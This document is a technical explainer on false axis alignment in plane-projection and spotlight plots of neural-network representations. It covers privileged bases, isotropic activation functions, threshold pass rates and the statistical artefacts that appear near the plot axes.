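# False axis alignment in low-dimensional plots of neural representations

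## Neurons, directions and what it means for a basis to be privileged

An artificial neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, one per neuron. That list is the layer's representation of the input. If the layer has n neurons, the list gives the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space, or equivalently the vector from the origin to that point. Ten thousand images produce a cloud of ten thousand points, and researchers study the cloud's shape to learn how the network encodes its inputs.

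Each coordinate axis of this space belongs to one neuron: moving a point along the third axis changes the output of neuron 3 and nothing else. The unit vectors along the axes, ê₁ = (1, 0, …, 0) and so on, form the standard basis. Other bases describe the same cloud equally well. If one turns the axes rigidly about the origin, every point gets new coordinates, each a weighted mixture of all the neurons, while lengths, distances and angles stay as they were. Mathematicians write such a change as an orthogonal matrix R, one that satisfies RᵀR = I. (Orthogonal matrices include mirror reflections as well as rotations proper.)

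Researchers can't look at a cloud of points in 24 dimensions, let alone 4,000, so they project it onto planes spanned by pairs of axes and look for places where the points gather. False axis alignment occurs when points appear to gather along the axes or diagonals of such a plot even though the vectors themselves have no preferred direction. People use "no preferred direction" for at least three different claims.

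### Why researchers look for alignment

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) describes the introductory textbook picture, in which one neuron in a vision network responds to fur and another to grass. Neuroscientists call this a local code, and its units "grandmother neurons". In such a network, representations of furry things lie along the fur neuron's axis, so an investigator can detect fur from that neuron's activation alone. If fur instead lies along an oblique direction, each neuron responds partly to fur and partly to other concepts, and the investigator has to find the direction by other means.

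*Soft Matching Distance* (2023), a paper on comparing networks neuron by neuron, names the two positions. Under the "convergent basis hypothesis", separately trained networks arrive at similar individual neurons. Under the "arbitrary basis hypothesis", they arrive at similar clouds of points, but with randomly rotated axes. If the axes are arbitrary, studying single neurons reveals no more than studying random directions, but if they are not, any method that ignores rotations discards information.

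Recent work on language models suggests that whether the neuron basis is privileged depends on where in the network one looks. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for circuits that make verbs agree with their subjects. A circuit here is a small set of units that still produces the behaviour when the experimenters fix all the other units at their average values. Circuits were about 100 times smaller among neurons taken just after the activation function, the nonlinear step inside a layer, than among the coordinates one step later, where a matrix has mixed the neurons together. With a better way of scoring each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly.

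The mixed coordinates are not entirely arbitrary either. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied the residual stream, the running sum of layer outputs in a language model. They matched each coordinate of one model with the most similar coordinate of another, then repeated the comparison after a random rotation. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after rotation. The drop was small but appeared in all 12 pairs of models tested. A rotation fitted to maximise the match did far better than the original axes. When real alignment is this weak, even a faint artefact in a plot can mislead readers.

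De Varda and colleagues also separate two questions that people often confuse when they call an axis "meaningful". An axis may recur across independently trained networks without matching any concept a person would recognise. A neuron may also respond to several unrelated things (polysemanticity) and still carry more information about one of them than a random direction does.

### How an activation function singles out the axes

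A privileged basis is a set of directions that the network's design or training singles out. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains the idea through a case with no such basis. Suppose a layer's output x goes straight into a weight matrix W, as happens with word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. If we multiply every x by an invertible matrix M and replace W with WM⁻¹, the next layer still receives WM⁻¹Mx = Wx. The network computes the same function in different coordinates, so its design does not favour the original ones.

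If an activation function σ sits between x and W, the next layer receives Wσ(x). The substitution then works only if some fixed matrix B satisfies σ(Mx) = Bσ(x) for every x, so that replacing W with WB⁻¹ undoes the change. Very few matrices M satisfy this condition. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) identifies them for several common activation functions. For ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, M may only reorder the neurons and scale each by a positive factor. These are exactly the matrices that map the set of positive half-axes onto itself. For tanh, *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) gives reorderings combined with changes of sign. Neither function allows a rotation by, say, ten degrees.

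The cause is that these functions act elementwise, on one coordinate at a time. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, sets the usual elementwise tanh beside a version that acts on the length of the whole vector:

- elementwise tanh: f(x) = Σᵢ tanh(x·êᵢ) êᵢ
- isotropic tanh: f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) x̂

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x, and x̂ = x/‖x‖ is the unit vector in its direction. Elementwise tanh squashes each coordinate separately to between −1 and 1, whereas isotropic tanh squashes the length and leaves the direction unchanged. The two give the same result for a vector that lies on an axis.

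Isotropic and elementwise tanh agree on the axes but differ elsewhere. In two dimensions, the vector (2, 0) has length 2, and both functions shorten it to tanh(2) = 0.96. The vector (1.41, 1.41) also has length 2 but lies on the diagonal. Isotropic tanh again shortens it to 0.96, whereas elementwise tanh gives (0.89, 0.89), which has length 1.26. Elementwise tanh also changes the direction of any vector that isn't on an axis or a diagonal. For example, it turns a vector of length 2 that lies 20 degrees from the first axis into one that lies about 32 degrees from it. The difference in output length between the axes and the main diagonal can grow with the number of neurons, n, because the output of elementwise tanh can never be longer than 1 along an axis but can approach √n along the main diagonal, or 4.9 for a layer of 24 neurons.

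Isotropic tanh has no privileged directions, because rotating its input gives the same result as rotating its output. A rotation R preserves length, so f(Rx) = tanh(‖Rx‖) Rx/‖Rx‖ = R tanh(‖x‖) x̂ = R f(x). The same argument holds for any function of the form f(x) = σ(‖x‖) x̂. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (Bird, 2026) gives this general form. In a network made only of such functions, the word "neuron" loses much of its usual meaning, since the axes are one choice of coordinates among infinitely many.

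Elhage and colleagues stress in the superposition paper that features often fail to align with a privileged basis even where one exists. A privileged basis only makes it reasonable to ask whether they do. Godfrey and colleagues tested the link between privileged bases and alignment in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They counted how many coordinates matched a recognisable visual concept, then rotated the axes by increasing amounts and counted again. The count fell with rotation in the ordinary network but not in a copy without the activation function at the point of measurement, although that copy started with far fewer matching coordinates.

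Training algorithms, like activation functions, may privilege a basis. The argument with M and W implies that the residual stream should have no special axes, but Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found extreme values concentrated on a few coordinates. After ruling out two other explanations, they provisionally attributed this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales the update to each weight separately and so depends on the axes in which the weights are stored. A network whose architecture appears to favor no axes can therefore still acquire special ones in training, so an unexpected cluster on an axis is worth investigating before dismissing it.

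### Equal variance, rotation invariance and the absence of a special basis

Statisticians often call a cloud isotropic when it has equal variance in every direction. Its covariance matrix is then s²I, and the variance along any unit vector u is uᵀ(s²I)u = s². This definition describes only the average squared spread in each direction.

Rotation invariance is a stronger condition. It requires the cloud's whole probability distribution to stay the same after any rotation about the origin, so the density of points at x depends only on the length of x.

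No basis is special if the process that produced the cloud was just as likely to produce any rotated copy of it. A single cloud can still be very lopsided, as long as the lopsidedness could have pointed in any direction. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah mean this when they describe arbitrary coordinates as "no more likely to encode information than random directions".

Three artificial clouds show how far apart these conditions lie.

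In a **Gaussian ball**, each coordinate is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The joint density is proportional to the product of n factors exp(−xᵢ²/2), which equals exp(−‖x‖²/2). This depends only on the length of x, so the cloud is rotation-invariant. It also meets the other two conditions. No non-Gaussian distribution with independent coordinates is rotation-invariant.

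Rescaling a data set to have equal variance in every direction does not make it rotation-invariant. Suppose each coordinate is drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, so that the data fill a cube. Every coordinate has variance 1/3 and no two are correlated, so the variance is 1/3 in every direction, but the cube still has corners. In two dimensions, the cube is a square whose edge is at distance 1 along an axis and √2 along a diagonal. The number of points per degree of angle is proportional to the square of that distance, so there are twice as many points per degree along the diagonals as along the axes, and a plot that shows this extra angular density is correct.

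**A cluster in a random direction.** In this example, 90% of the points come from the Gaussian ball and the other 10% form a tight cluster at distance 5 from the origin, in a random direction. The variance along that direction is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 5² = 3.15, compared with 0.9 in every perpendicular direction. The distribution is clearly not a ball, but the cluster is no more related to the standard basis than to any other.

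| Cloud | Equal variance | Rotation-invariant | No basis special |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian ball | yes | yes | yes |
| Uniform cube | yes | no | no |
| Cluster in a random direction | no | no | yes |

The random cluster is the case that matters most for trained networks. Real data contain groups of similar inputs, and a network made entirely of isotropic functions can place such a group wherever it is useful, so Bird warns against inferring a rotation-invariant cloud from isotropic functions. A cluster in such a network is unremarkable, but clusters that kept landing on the axes across training runs would need an explanation. It helps to reserve "isotropic" for functions that commute with every rotation and for networks made of them, and to use "rotation-invariant" for clouds.

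### How rarely a random direction lies near an axis

In high dimensions, a direction is unlikely to lie close to an axis by chance. The squared coordinates of a unit vector in n dimensions add up to 1. If the vector's direction is random, they all have the same expected value, 1/n, so a typical coordinate has size about 1/√n. With 24 neurons that is 0.20, which puts the vector about 78 degrees from any given axis. Even the largest of the 24 coordinates is usually only about 0.44.

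Vectors very close to an axis are rarer than these averages suggest. The probability that a random vector in 24 dimensions lies within 30 degrees of any axis, counting both ends of each, is about 5 in 10 million. A sample of 60,000 such vectors would contain 0.03 of them on average. If many representations lie that close to the axes, something other than chance has aligned them.

This made one of Bird's observations puzzling. Bird trained autoencoders, networks that squeeze an image through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it, and in some of them every component was isotropic. Plots of their representations were mostly smooth, but some showed faint hot spots, patches of slightly higher density. Some patches lay along the axes of the plotted plane (aligned) and others along its diagonals (anti-aligned). A hidden asymmetry in the code or the training could have caused them, so Bird replaced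 the network with 60,000 vectors drawn from a Gaussian ball in 24 dimensions, and used a fresh random basis for each plot in place of the neurons. Patches of excess or missing density still appeared along the plotted axes, even though this cloud has no preferred direction in any of the three senses. This suggested that the plotting method itself was producing them.

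## How the plots are made and which vectors they leave out

Those plots are made with Bird's Privileged-Plane Projective (PPP) method. For every pair of basis vectors, it keeps the representations that lie close to the plane through that pair, then overlays the results from all the planes in a single plane-projection plot. A layer of 24 neurons has 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 such planes, so one plot combines 276 views of the same set of representations. If the distribution of representations has no preferred direction, at least 97% of them appear in none of the views.

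### From a representation to a point on the plot

The method needs a set of unit vectors, usually the standard basis, and a set of representations. For each pair b₁ and b₂, Bird does the following:

1. Make the pair orthonormal, meaning that both vectors have length 1 and meet at a right angle. The first vector stays as it is, so e₁ = b₁. For the second, subtract the part of b₂ that points along b₁ and rescale the remainder to length 1: e₂ = (b₂ − (b₂·b₁)b₁) / ‖b₂ − (b₂·b₁)b₁‖. This is the Gram–Schmidt procedure, and it changes nothing if the pair comes from the standard basis.
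2. Stack e₁ and e₂ as the two rows of a matrix E and compute w = Ev for each representation v. The two entries of w are the coordinates of v within the plane.
3. Keep v only if ‖w‖/‖v‖ > ε, where the threshold ε is a number between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat for every pair, and put all the surviving points w on one set of axes.
5. Replace each point with a narrow Gaussian bump, add up the bumps on a fine grid, and colour the grid by the total.

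Bird prints the formula in step 2 as w = (EᵀE)⁻¹Eᵀv, but EᵀE is an n × n matrix of rank 2, so it has no inverse. Since the rows of E are orthonormal, Ev gives the coordinates.

The ratio in step 3 is the cosine of the angle between v and the plane. Bird set ε to 0.75 throughout, so a representation had to lie within 41.4 degrees of a plane to appear there.

In a layer of four neurons, the representation v = (3, 2, 1, 1) has length √15 ≈ 3.87. In the plane of neurons 1 and 2, its coordinates are (3, 2) and its length is 3.61, or 93% of the full length, so v passes. It also passes in the planes of neurons 1 and 3 and of neurons 1 and 4, where it appears at (3, 1) with a length of 3.16, or 82% of the full length. It fails in the other three planes, where the share is 58% or less, so this one representation produces three points in total.

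The Gram–Schmidt step matters when the basis vectors are not perpendicular, as in some of Bird's experiments with unusual activation functions. Suppose b₁ and b₂ are 60 degrees apart, and someone writes each point as c₁b₁ + c₂b₂ and plots c₁ against c₂ on ordinary perpendicular axes. A round cloud then becomes an ellipse, 1.73 times as long along one diagonal as along the other, which a reader would mistake for anti-alignment. Gram–Schmidt keeps the cloud round, but b₂ appears at its true angle of 60 degrees, so the vertical axis no longer represents a basis vector. If other pairs meet at other angles, their second vectors appear at different angles in the overlay, and a cluster along one of them will be hard to recognise.

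### Each pair once, or in both orders

A combination plot uses each pair of basis vectors once. A permutation plot uses both orders, (b₁, b₂) and (b₂, b₁). With perpendicular vectors, reversing the order swaps the two coordinates, so every point at (3, 2) gains a mirror image at (2, 3). (One sentence in Bird's earlier paper attaches the two names the wrong way round.)

The mirror images double the number of points without adding information, and they make the plot symmetric about its rising diagonal regardless of the data. A patch slightly to one side of that diagonal has a mirror image on the other side, and smoothing can merge the two into one patch centred on the diagonal. Bird preferred combination plots because permutation plots were more prone to statistical artefacts and averaged away real asymmetries.

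If the software lists each pair in a combination plot with the lower-numbered neuron first, neuron 1 is always on the horizontal axis and neuron 24 is always on the vertical axis. Representations clustered along neuron 1 will then appear only along the horizontal axis, while those clustered along neuron 12 will appear along both. The numbering of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so a difference between the two axes may mean very little.

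### The rotating cone

Bird's earlier tool, the Spotlight Resonance Method (SRM), examines the same planes by counting instead of projecting. Bird compares it to sweeping a spotlight around a dark room and counting the dust particles in the beam. For each pair of basis vectors, the method builds a matrix that rotates the first one within their plane. When the two are perpendicular, the spotlight at angle θ points along

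u(θ) = cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂,

apart from the choice of which way to turn. The result at each angle is the fraction of representations inside a cone around u(θ):

f(θ) = (number of representations v with v̂·u(θ) ≥ ε) / (total number of representations).

Here v̂ is v rescaled to length 1, and ε is the cosine of the angle between the cone's centre line and its edge. Bird usually sets ε to 0.9, which gives an angle of 25.8 degrees. A graph of f against θ has one curve for each plane and one for their mean. Peaks at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees indicate alignment, and peaks halfway between them indicate anti-alignment. For reference, Bird also draws the curve that the basis vectors would produce.

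The two methods select the same representations if they use the same ε. If s is the share of v's length that lies in the plane and θᵥ is the direction of v's projection onto the plane, then v̂·u(θ) = s cos(θ − θᵥ). This is largest at θ = θᵥ, where it equals s. So v lies in the cone at some angle if and only if s is at least ε, which is the PPP condition.

The PPP method then plots v once per plane, at its own angle and in-plane length, while SRM discards the length and counts v at every angle within arccos(ε/s) of θᵥ, up to 25.8 degrees on either side for a vector that lies in the plane. SRM therefore blurs narrow clusters, and Bird developed the PPP method partly to avoid this blurring.

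SRM graphs that draw a separate curve for every plane can also mislead. At each quarter turn, the spotlight points along a basis vector or its opposite, so all the planes that contain that vector must give the same count. With 24 standard axes, 23 curves meet at each such point. This overlap can look like a signal at the axes even in an untrained network, and Bird warns readers not to treat it as one.

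### How many random vectors pass

How full should a plane-projection plot be if the cloud has no preferred direction? For a rotation-invariant cloud, the share of vectors that pass in any one plane is

(1 − ε²)^((n−2)/2).

Only directions matter, so proving this for the Gaussian ball is enough. Let A = x₁² + x₂² be the squared length within the plane, and let B be the sum of the other n − 2 squared coordinates. The vector passes if A > ε²(A + B), which rearranges to A > cB with c = ε²/(1 − ε²). The sum of two squared standard normal variables exceeds any a ≥ 0 with probability exp(−a/2), so for a given B the vector passes with probability exp(−cB/2).

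The last step is to average over B. Because B is a sum of n − 2 independent squares, the average is a product of n − 2 equal factors. Each factor is the mean of exp(−cx²/2) for a standard normal x, which is 1/√(1 + c). Since 1 + c = 1/(1 − ε²), each factor equals √(1 − ε²), and multiplying the n − 2 factors gives the formula.

The formula above is the r = 2 case of a more general result. *An exponential improvement for Ramsey lower bounds* (2025), a combinatorics paper, includes a proof that the share of a random vector's squared length that lies in a fixed r-dimensional subspace follows the beta distribution Beta(r/2, (n − r)/2).

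Bird's simulation had n = 24, ε = 0.75 and 60,000 vectors. The share is 0.4375¹¹, or about 1 in 8,900. That leaves 6.7 vectors per plane on average, and about 1,860 points in the whole plot. The number falls quickly as the layer gets wider:

| Neurons | Planes | Share passing in one plane | Vectors per plane | Points in the plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 66 | 1.6% | 962 | 63,500 |
| 18 | 153 | 0.13% | 81 | 12,300 |
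| 24 | 276 | 0.011% | 6.7 | 1,860 |
| 32 | 496 | 0.0004% | 0.25 | 123 |

The 41.4-degree threshold is strict in 24 dimensions. To pass, a vector must have at least 56% of its squared length in the plane, but a random vector has only 2/24, or 8%, on average. The threshold sounds generous because we picture it in three dimensions, where two-thirds of random vectors would pass.

A typical plane contains fewer than seven vectors, too few to show much, so it makes sense to overlay the planes. The total number of points depends strongly on the threshold. At ε = 0.5 the same 60,000 vectors would give about 700,000 points, and at ε = 0.9 the whole plot would contain 0.2 points on average. Bird found similar structures in networks at higher thresholds, but with fewer points to define them.

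A count of about 1,860 points does not by itself show that the cloud is rotation-invariant. *The hedgehog uniquely minimises every p-energy* (2026), a paper on energy-minimising maps, proves that the same beta distribution holds when the vector is fixed and the plane is random. So if an experimenter chooses the basis at random, every cloud of 60,000 vectors in 24 dimensions gives 1,860 points on average, however lopsided it is. For example, if all 60,000 vectors point in nearly the same direction, the plot will be empty for at least 97% of random bases and will contain 60,000 points or more for the rest.

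This may be relevant to Bird's typical count of about 2,000 points for isotropic networks, given in a discussion of networks with 18 neurons. With 18 neurons, a rotation-invariant cloud of 60,000 vectors would give about 12,300. The representations may have been lopsided, with their main directions away from the planes, or the count may come from networks with 24 neurons, for which the expected count is close to 2,000.

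### Why an empty spotlight graph proves little

SRM at ε = 0.9 is far more selective. Cook (2023), in *Area and volume of hypersphere cap*, gives the formula for the surface area of a cap on an n-dimensional sphere. Dividing by the area of the whole sphere gives the chance that a random vector falls inside a cone of half-angle φ:

½ I((n−1)/2, ½), evaluated at sin²φ,

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function, available in most statistics software. For n = 24 and ε = 0.9, sin²φ is 0.19 and the probability is 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, about one in two billion. (Bird's own expression for the expected value is twice as large as it should be for a single cone. For a half-angle of 90 degrees it gives 1, although such a cone covers only half of the space.)

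In a test set of 10,000 images, the expected number of random vectors in the cone is 0.0000046. Bird's graphs for untrained networks are close to zero, which Bird correctly attributes to how little of the space the cone covers. At this setting, however, a steady curve without oscillations does not rule out a skew towards the privileged basis, although Bird writes that it does. If representations fell near the axes 10,000 times as often as expected by chance, a cone pointed at an axis would still contain only 0.046 representations on average, and the curve would still be flat at zero.

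An extremely concentrated cloud can also be missing from the graph. Suppose every representation points along (1, 1, …, 1), the direction in which all 24 neurons are equally active. That direction is 73 degrees from the nearest direction in any of the planes, far outside a cone of 25.8 degrees, so the graph is zero at every angle, just as it is for the Gaussian ball.

A wider cone gives a measurable baseline: at ε = 0.6, about 8 in 10,000 random vectors fall inside it. In one test with 24 neurons, Bird saw a signal only after lowering ε to 0.6, where the untrained network also gave values above zero. The untrained network's curve had four small, regular peaks, which Bird suggested might have come from bounded activations or the geometry of the test.

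### Patterns that cannot appear

The threshold also determines which structures a plane-projection plot can show. If a vector has k neurons active with equal magnitude and either sign, and the rest are silent, a plane through two of the active neurons contains 2/k of its squared length. The vector therefore passes only if 2/k > ε². At ε = 0.75 that means k < 3.56, so of these vectors, only those with one, two or three active neurons can appear.

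A vector with one active neuron lies on an axis and appears in all 23 planes that contain that axis. A vector with two active neurons appears once, on a diagonal. One with three appears on a diagonal in three different planes, each time at 82% of its true length, so a bright diagonal could come from vectors with either two or three active neurons. A vector with four is left out of the plots because even the best plane contains only 71% of its length, just below the threshold.

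Real activations are seldom equal. The general rule for the standard basis is that a representation appears somewhere in the plot only if its two largest squared coordinates add up to more than 56% of its squared length.

The direction in which every neuron is equally active is the extreme case. Bird calls this anti-aligned too, although it is far from the diagonals of every plane. With 18 neurons, only a third of its length lies in each plane. Bird uses this to explain why the plots of some trained networks contained even fewer points than those of isotropic networks, suggesting that the representations may have gathered in narrow beams that the threshold excluded. That is plausible, but the plot alone can't confirm it, because the threshold would also exclude beams in many other directions.

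Lowering the threshold enough to admit vectors with all 18 neurons equally active would make the plot barely selective. ε would have to be below 1/3, and 39% of random vectors would then pass in any given plane. In wider layers the corresponding figure falls only slightly, towards a limit of 36.8%.

Even a small reduction in ε can create false alignment. Take a representation in which two neurons are equally active and the rest are inactive, which belongs on a diagonal. Its projection onto a plane containing only one of the active neurons keeps 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 of its length. The plot leaves it out at ε = 0.75 but includes it at ε = 0.7, where it falls on the axis because its other coordinate in that plane is zero. A layer of 24 neurons has 44 such planes and one plane containing both active neurons, so the representation appears 44 times on an axis and once on a diagonal. Bird doesn't give this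 as the reason for choosing 0.75, but it is a good reason to keep ε above 0.707.

### The dark centre and the shared colour scale

Most plane-projection plots have a dark disc in the middle, including the plot of the Gaussian ball, which is densest at the origin. A dark disc therefore doesn't imply that the cloud is hollow.

According to Bird, the disc appears because the threshold admits little volume near the origin. At distance r from the centre of the plot, it admits vectors up to 0.88r away from the plane. Of the 24 dimensions, 22 are perpendicular to the plane, so halving r divides the admitted volume by 2²², or about 4 million. A cloud of uniform density would therefore look dark in the middle.

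Bird also says that vectors near the origin often fail the threshold, which is true but potentially misleading. In a rotation-invariant cloud, long vectors fail exactly as often, because the threshold depends only on a ratio of lengths. Short vectors are rare because so little of the space lies close to the origin. Of 60,000 vectors from the Gaussian ball in 24 dimensions, the expected number with length below 2 is 0.08. A typical vector has length 4.9, and those that pass have on average about 77% of their length in the plane, so the points form a ring at a radius of about 3.8. An ordinary projection of the same cloud, with no threshold, is brightest in the middle, with 39% of the points within a radius of 1. Those central points are mostly long vectors pointing away from the plane, and the threshold removes them.

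Bird shows each network as a row of plots taken at successive stages of training, and sets the colour scale by the brightest spot in the whole row. This makes the stages comparable but hides weak structure in the early ones. In the networks with ordinary tanh, the number of points rose from about 2,000 early in training to about 200,000 at the end, so the first plots look black on the shared scale. Bird points out that the black does not mean that representations are absent.

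The same scale has the opposite effect in the isotropic rows. Their peak densities are much lower, so the colours span a smaller range and random fluctuations become visible. The same colour can therefore represent very different densities in an isotropic row and a tanh row. Giving each plot its own scale would reveal the early structure but amplify the noise in every sparse plot. Printing each plot's peak density and number of points beside it would let readers judge for themselves.

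The Gaussian bumps can add to the confusion when there are few points, because a single isolated representation becomes a round spot that looks like a small cluster. Bird chose this display for its appearance and notes that a scatter plot would also work, with colour showing each representation's angle to the plane. In a scatter plot, readers can see how many points make up a patch.

### Slices through data in statistics

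Statisticians have developed similar displays for other purposes. *A slice tour for finding hollowness in high-dimensional data* (Laa, Cook and Valencia, 2019) builds on the "grand tour", an animation that moves smoothly through many two-dimensional projections of a data set. The slice tour highlights the points closer than a cutoff h to the current plane and fades the rest. This can reveal features that projections hide. For example, in a classic artificial data set with five variables, thin slices show the word "EUREKA" in the middle of the point cloud.

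The slice tour selects points by their distance from the plane, so its plots lack the dark centre seen in PPP plots. In a Gaussian ball, a vector's coordinates within a plane are independent of its distance from that plane, so a slice has the same bright centre as the full projection, with fewer points. PPP's angular threshold turns the same cloud into a ring. Bird found that the angular threshold worked better in practice than a distance cutoff and showed alignment more clearly. Bird also mentions a hybrid of the two, but left it out for simplicity.

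Distance cutoffs also cause problems in higher dimensions. In the later paper *Hole or Grain?*, Laa, Cook and colleagues (2020) calculate that when h is a tenth of the radius of a uniformly filled ball, a slice contains 15% of the points in three dimensions, 2% in four and 0.2% in five. To compensate, the slice tour thickens the slice as dimensions are added, with a default h of 0.1 of the radius in three dimensions and 0.46 in five. In 24 dimensions, the same rule would set h to 0.90 of the radius, and the slice would contain 31% of the points. Laa and colleagues intend their methods for fairly small numbers of variables and recommend reducing the dimensions of larger data sets first.

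Laa and colleagues' later method calculates what an unstructured cloud should look like, which plane-projection plots do not. It divides each plane into sectors and rings and compares the points inside the slice with those outside it. The reference cloud is rotation-invariant, so every sector should contain the same number of points. The rings need weights because projected points pile up near the centre. The share of projected points beyond a fraction r of the ball's radius is (1 − r²)^(p/2), where p is the number of dimensions. This formula has the same form as the pass rate above, but its exponent is p/2 instead of (p − 2)/2 because their points fill the ball, whereas the pass rate depends only on directions.

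They then ignore any difference smaller than the expected sampling error. For a count of N independent points, the relative error is about 1/√N. One could apply this rule to Bird's simulation by dividing the plot into 16 equal sectors. Each would contain about 116 of the 1,860 points, with an error of about 9%, so a sector that differed from the average by much more than 9% would look like real structure. But the rule holds only if the points in a sector come from different representations, and near the axes a single representation can supply 23 of them.

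## Why the axes of a combined plot are noisier than its diagonals

When one plot overlays 276 planes, many of the points near its axes come from the same few representations, whereas points near the diagonals mostly come from different ones. If slightly more representations than usual lie near an axis, the plot repeats each of them up to 23 times, which makes the surplus visible. Bird demonstrated this with the simulated plots of a Gaussian ball, for which the expected size of the effect can also be calculated.

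Each of these plots uses a new sample and a new random basis. Bird identifies two plots with too few points along the axes and four with too many. These patches are far weaker than the beams in networks with ordinary tanh. The random basis was not strictly necessary, because the cloud is rotation-invariant and the standard basis would have given the same kinds of plots. However, using a random basis rules out the possibility that some part of the code is biased towards the standard one.

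### How often one vector appears

Two planes that share a basis vector meet along that vector's axis, while planes that share none meet only at the origin. For example, the plane of neurons 1 and 2 meets the plane of neurons 1 and 3 along axis 1. A vector close to axis 1 is therefore close to both planes, and to the other 21 planes that contain this axis.

The number of planes in which a vector appears is its multiplicity, m. To find it, let pᵢ be coordinate i's share of the vector's squared length, so that the 24 shares add up to 1. The vector appears in the plane of neurons i and j if pᵢ + pⱼ is greater than ε², which is 0.5625. Some examples for a layer of 24 neurons:

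| Largest shares of the squared length | Multiplicity |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 23 |
| 0.50, then six of 0.08 | 6 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 1 |

If one coordinate's share exceeds 0.5625, the vector passes in every pair that includes that coordinate. It can't pass in any other pair, because the remaining shares add up to less than 0.4375, so its multiplicity is exactly 23. A share above 0.5625 means that the coordinate's magnitude is more than 0.75 of the vector's length, which puts the vector within 41.4 degrees of an axis. Below, "near-axis vector" means a vector that meets this condition.

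Multiplicity falls gradually towards the diagonals. No vector can appear in two planes that share no axis, because those planes would together have to contain more than 112% of its squared length.

Repetition also explains the short straight lines that Bird noticed in the plots. Suppose a vector's first coordinate is 3.8 and its others are small. In the planes that contain axis 1, it appears at (3.8, x₂), (3.8, x₃) and so on, always at the same horizontal position but at different heights. If the vector has the typical length of 4.9, its other coordinates have a typical size of about 0.65, so most of the points fall between heights of −1.3 and 1.3 and form a vertical line across the horizontal axis.

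A vector near axis 12 produces two such lines in a combination plot, a vertical line of 12 points crossing the horizontal axis and a horizontal line of 11 points crossing the vertical axis. The lines are easiest to see far from the centre, where few other points hide them. Each line comes from a single representation, though it might look like a sharp edge in the cloud.

### The average plot is round

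For a rotation-invariant cloud, the expected density of points is the same at every angle around the plot. Repetition therefore does not make the axes brighter on average, even though it occurs mainly near them.

The proof starts with a single plane. Let R rotate that plane by any angle and leave all perpendicular directions unchanged. Because the cloud is rotation-invariant, Rv has the same probability distribution as v. R turns the plotted point w by the chosen angle but changes neither the length of w nor the length of v, so Rv passes the threshold exactly when v does. The expected density in the plane therefore depends only on the radius, not on the angle.

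The plot is the sum of 276 such planes. The expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations, even if the terms are strongly correlated, so the expected overlay is also circularly symmetric. Round Gaussian bumps preserve the symmetry. *Exact probability laws of random inner products* (2026) proves the corresponding fact for complex vectors, that the direction of the projection is uniformly distributed and independent of the share of the vector's length that lies in the plane.

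Each vector near an axis appears many times, but such vectors are rare enough that the repetition doesn't raise the expected density there. The artefact comes from variance, because the density near the axes tends to be further from its expected value, above or below, than the density near the diagonals. This is consistent with the simulated plots, which show both excesses and deficits near the axes. A method biased towards the axes would have produced excesses in most of them.

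### Averaging over planes that share an axis

Bird's explanation is that a position near a diagonal averages over independent quantities, whereas a position near an axis averages over correlated ones, so fluctuations there do not cancel (Bird's term for the missing cancellation is "regression to the mean"). A standard formula makes this precise. If k quantities each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their mean is

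(σ²/k)(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The variance of the sum contains k terms equal to σ² and k(k − 1) covariances equal to ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the formula.

Each axis belongs to 23 planes, so k = 23. If the counts in those planes were independent (ρ = 0), averaging them would reduce the variance to σ²/23 and the standard deviation by a factor of 4.8. If they were identical (ρ = 1), averaging them would leave the variance at σ².

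Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, express the same result as an effective sample size, k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). They study repeated answers from a language model, but the same algebra applies here. The effective sample size can't exceed 1/ρ, however many quantities one averages. They also show that the formula holds when some pairs are more correlated than others, provided that ρ is the average correlation over all pairs.

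For the simulated plots, ρ lies between the two extremes. Here ρ is the correlation, between any two planes that contain axis 1, in the number of points within 22.5 degrees of either end of that axis. For a Gaussian ball with n = 24 and ε = 0.75, numerical integration gives ρ = 0.68. The 23 planes are therefore equivalent to only 1.4 independent planes, and the upper limit, 1/ρ, is 1.5. The corresponding correlation for points within 22.5 degrees of a diagonal is 0.004.

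A correlation as high as 0.68 is possible even though the coordinates of a Gaussian vector are independent. The plot counts the vectors that pass a threshold, so the correlation depends on how often the same vector passes in both planes. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) gives an example of two numbers that have zero correlation, although the events that each falls below its 90th percentile have a correlation of 4/9. In the plane-projection plot, a large first coordinate makes a vector more likely to pass in all 23 planes at once.

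The correlation is also lower in a narrower wedge around the axis, because the points from a single vector spread out along a line and only some of them fall inside the wedge.

### Counting the points in a 24-neuron plot

For an exact account of the noise, add up the multiplicities. If the N vectors are independent, the total number of points C is the sum of N independent multiplicities, with

- mean N·E[m]
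- variance N(E[m²] − E[m]²), which is close to N·E[m²].

The approximation works because m is zero for nearly every vector, so E[m]² is negligible. A vector that appears once adds 1 to both the count and the sum of squares that determines the variance, while a near-axis vector, which appears 23 times, adds 23 to the count and 23² = 529 to the sum of squares.

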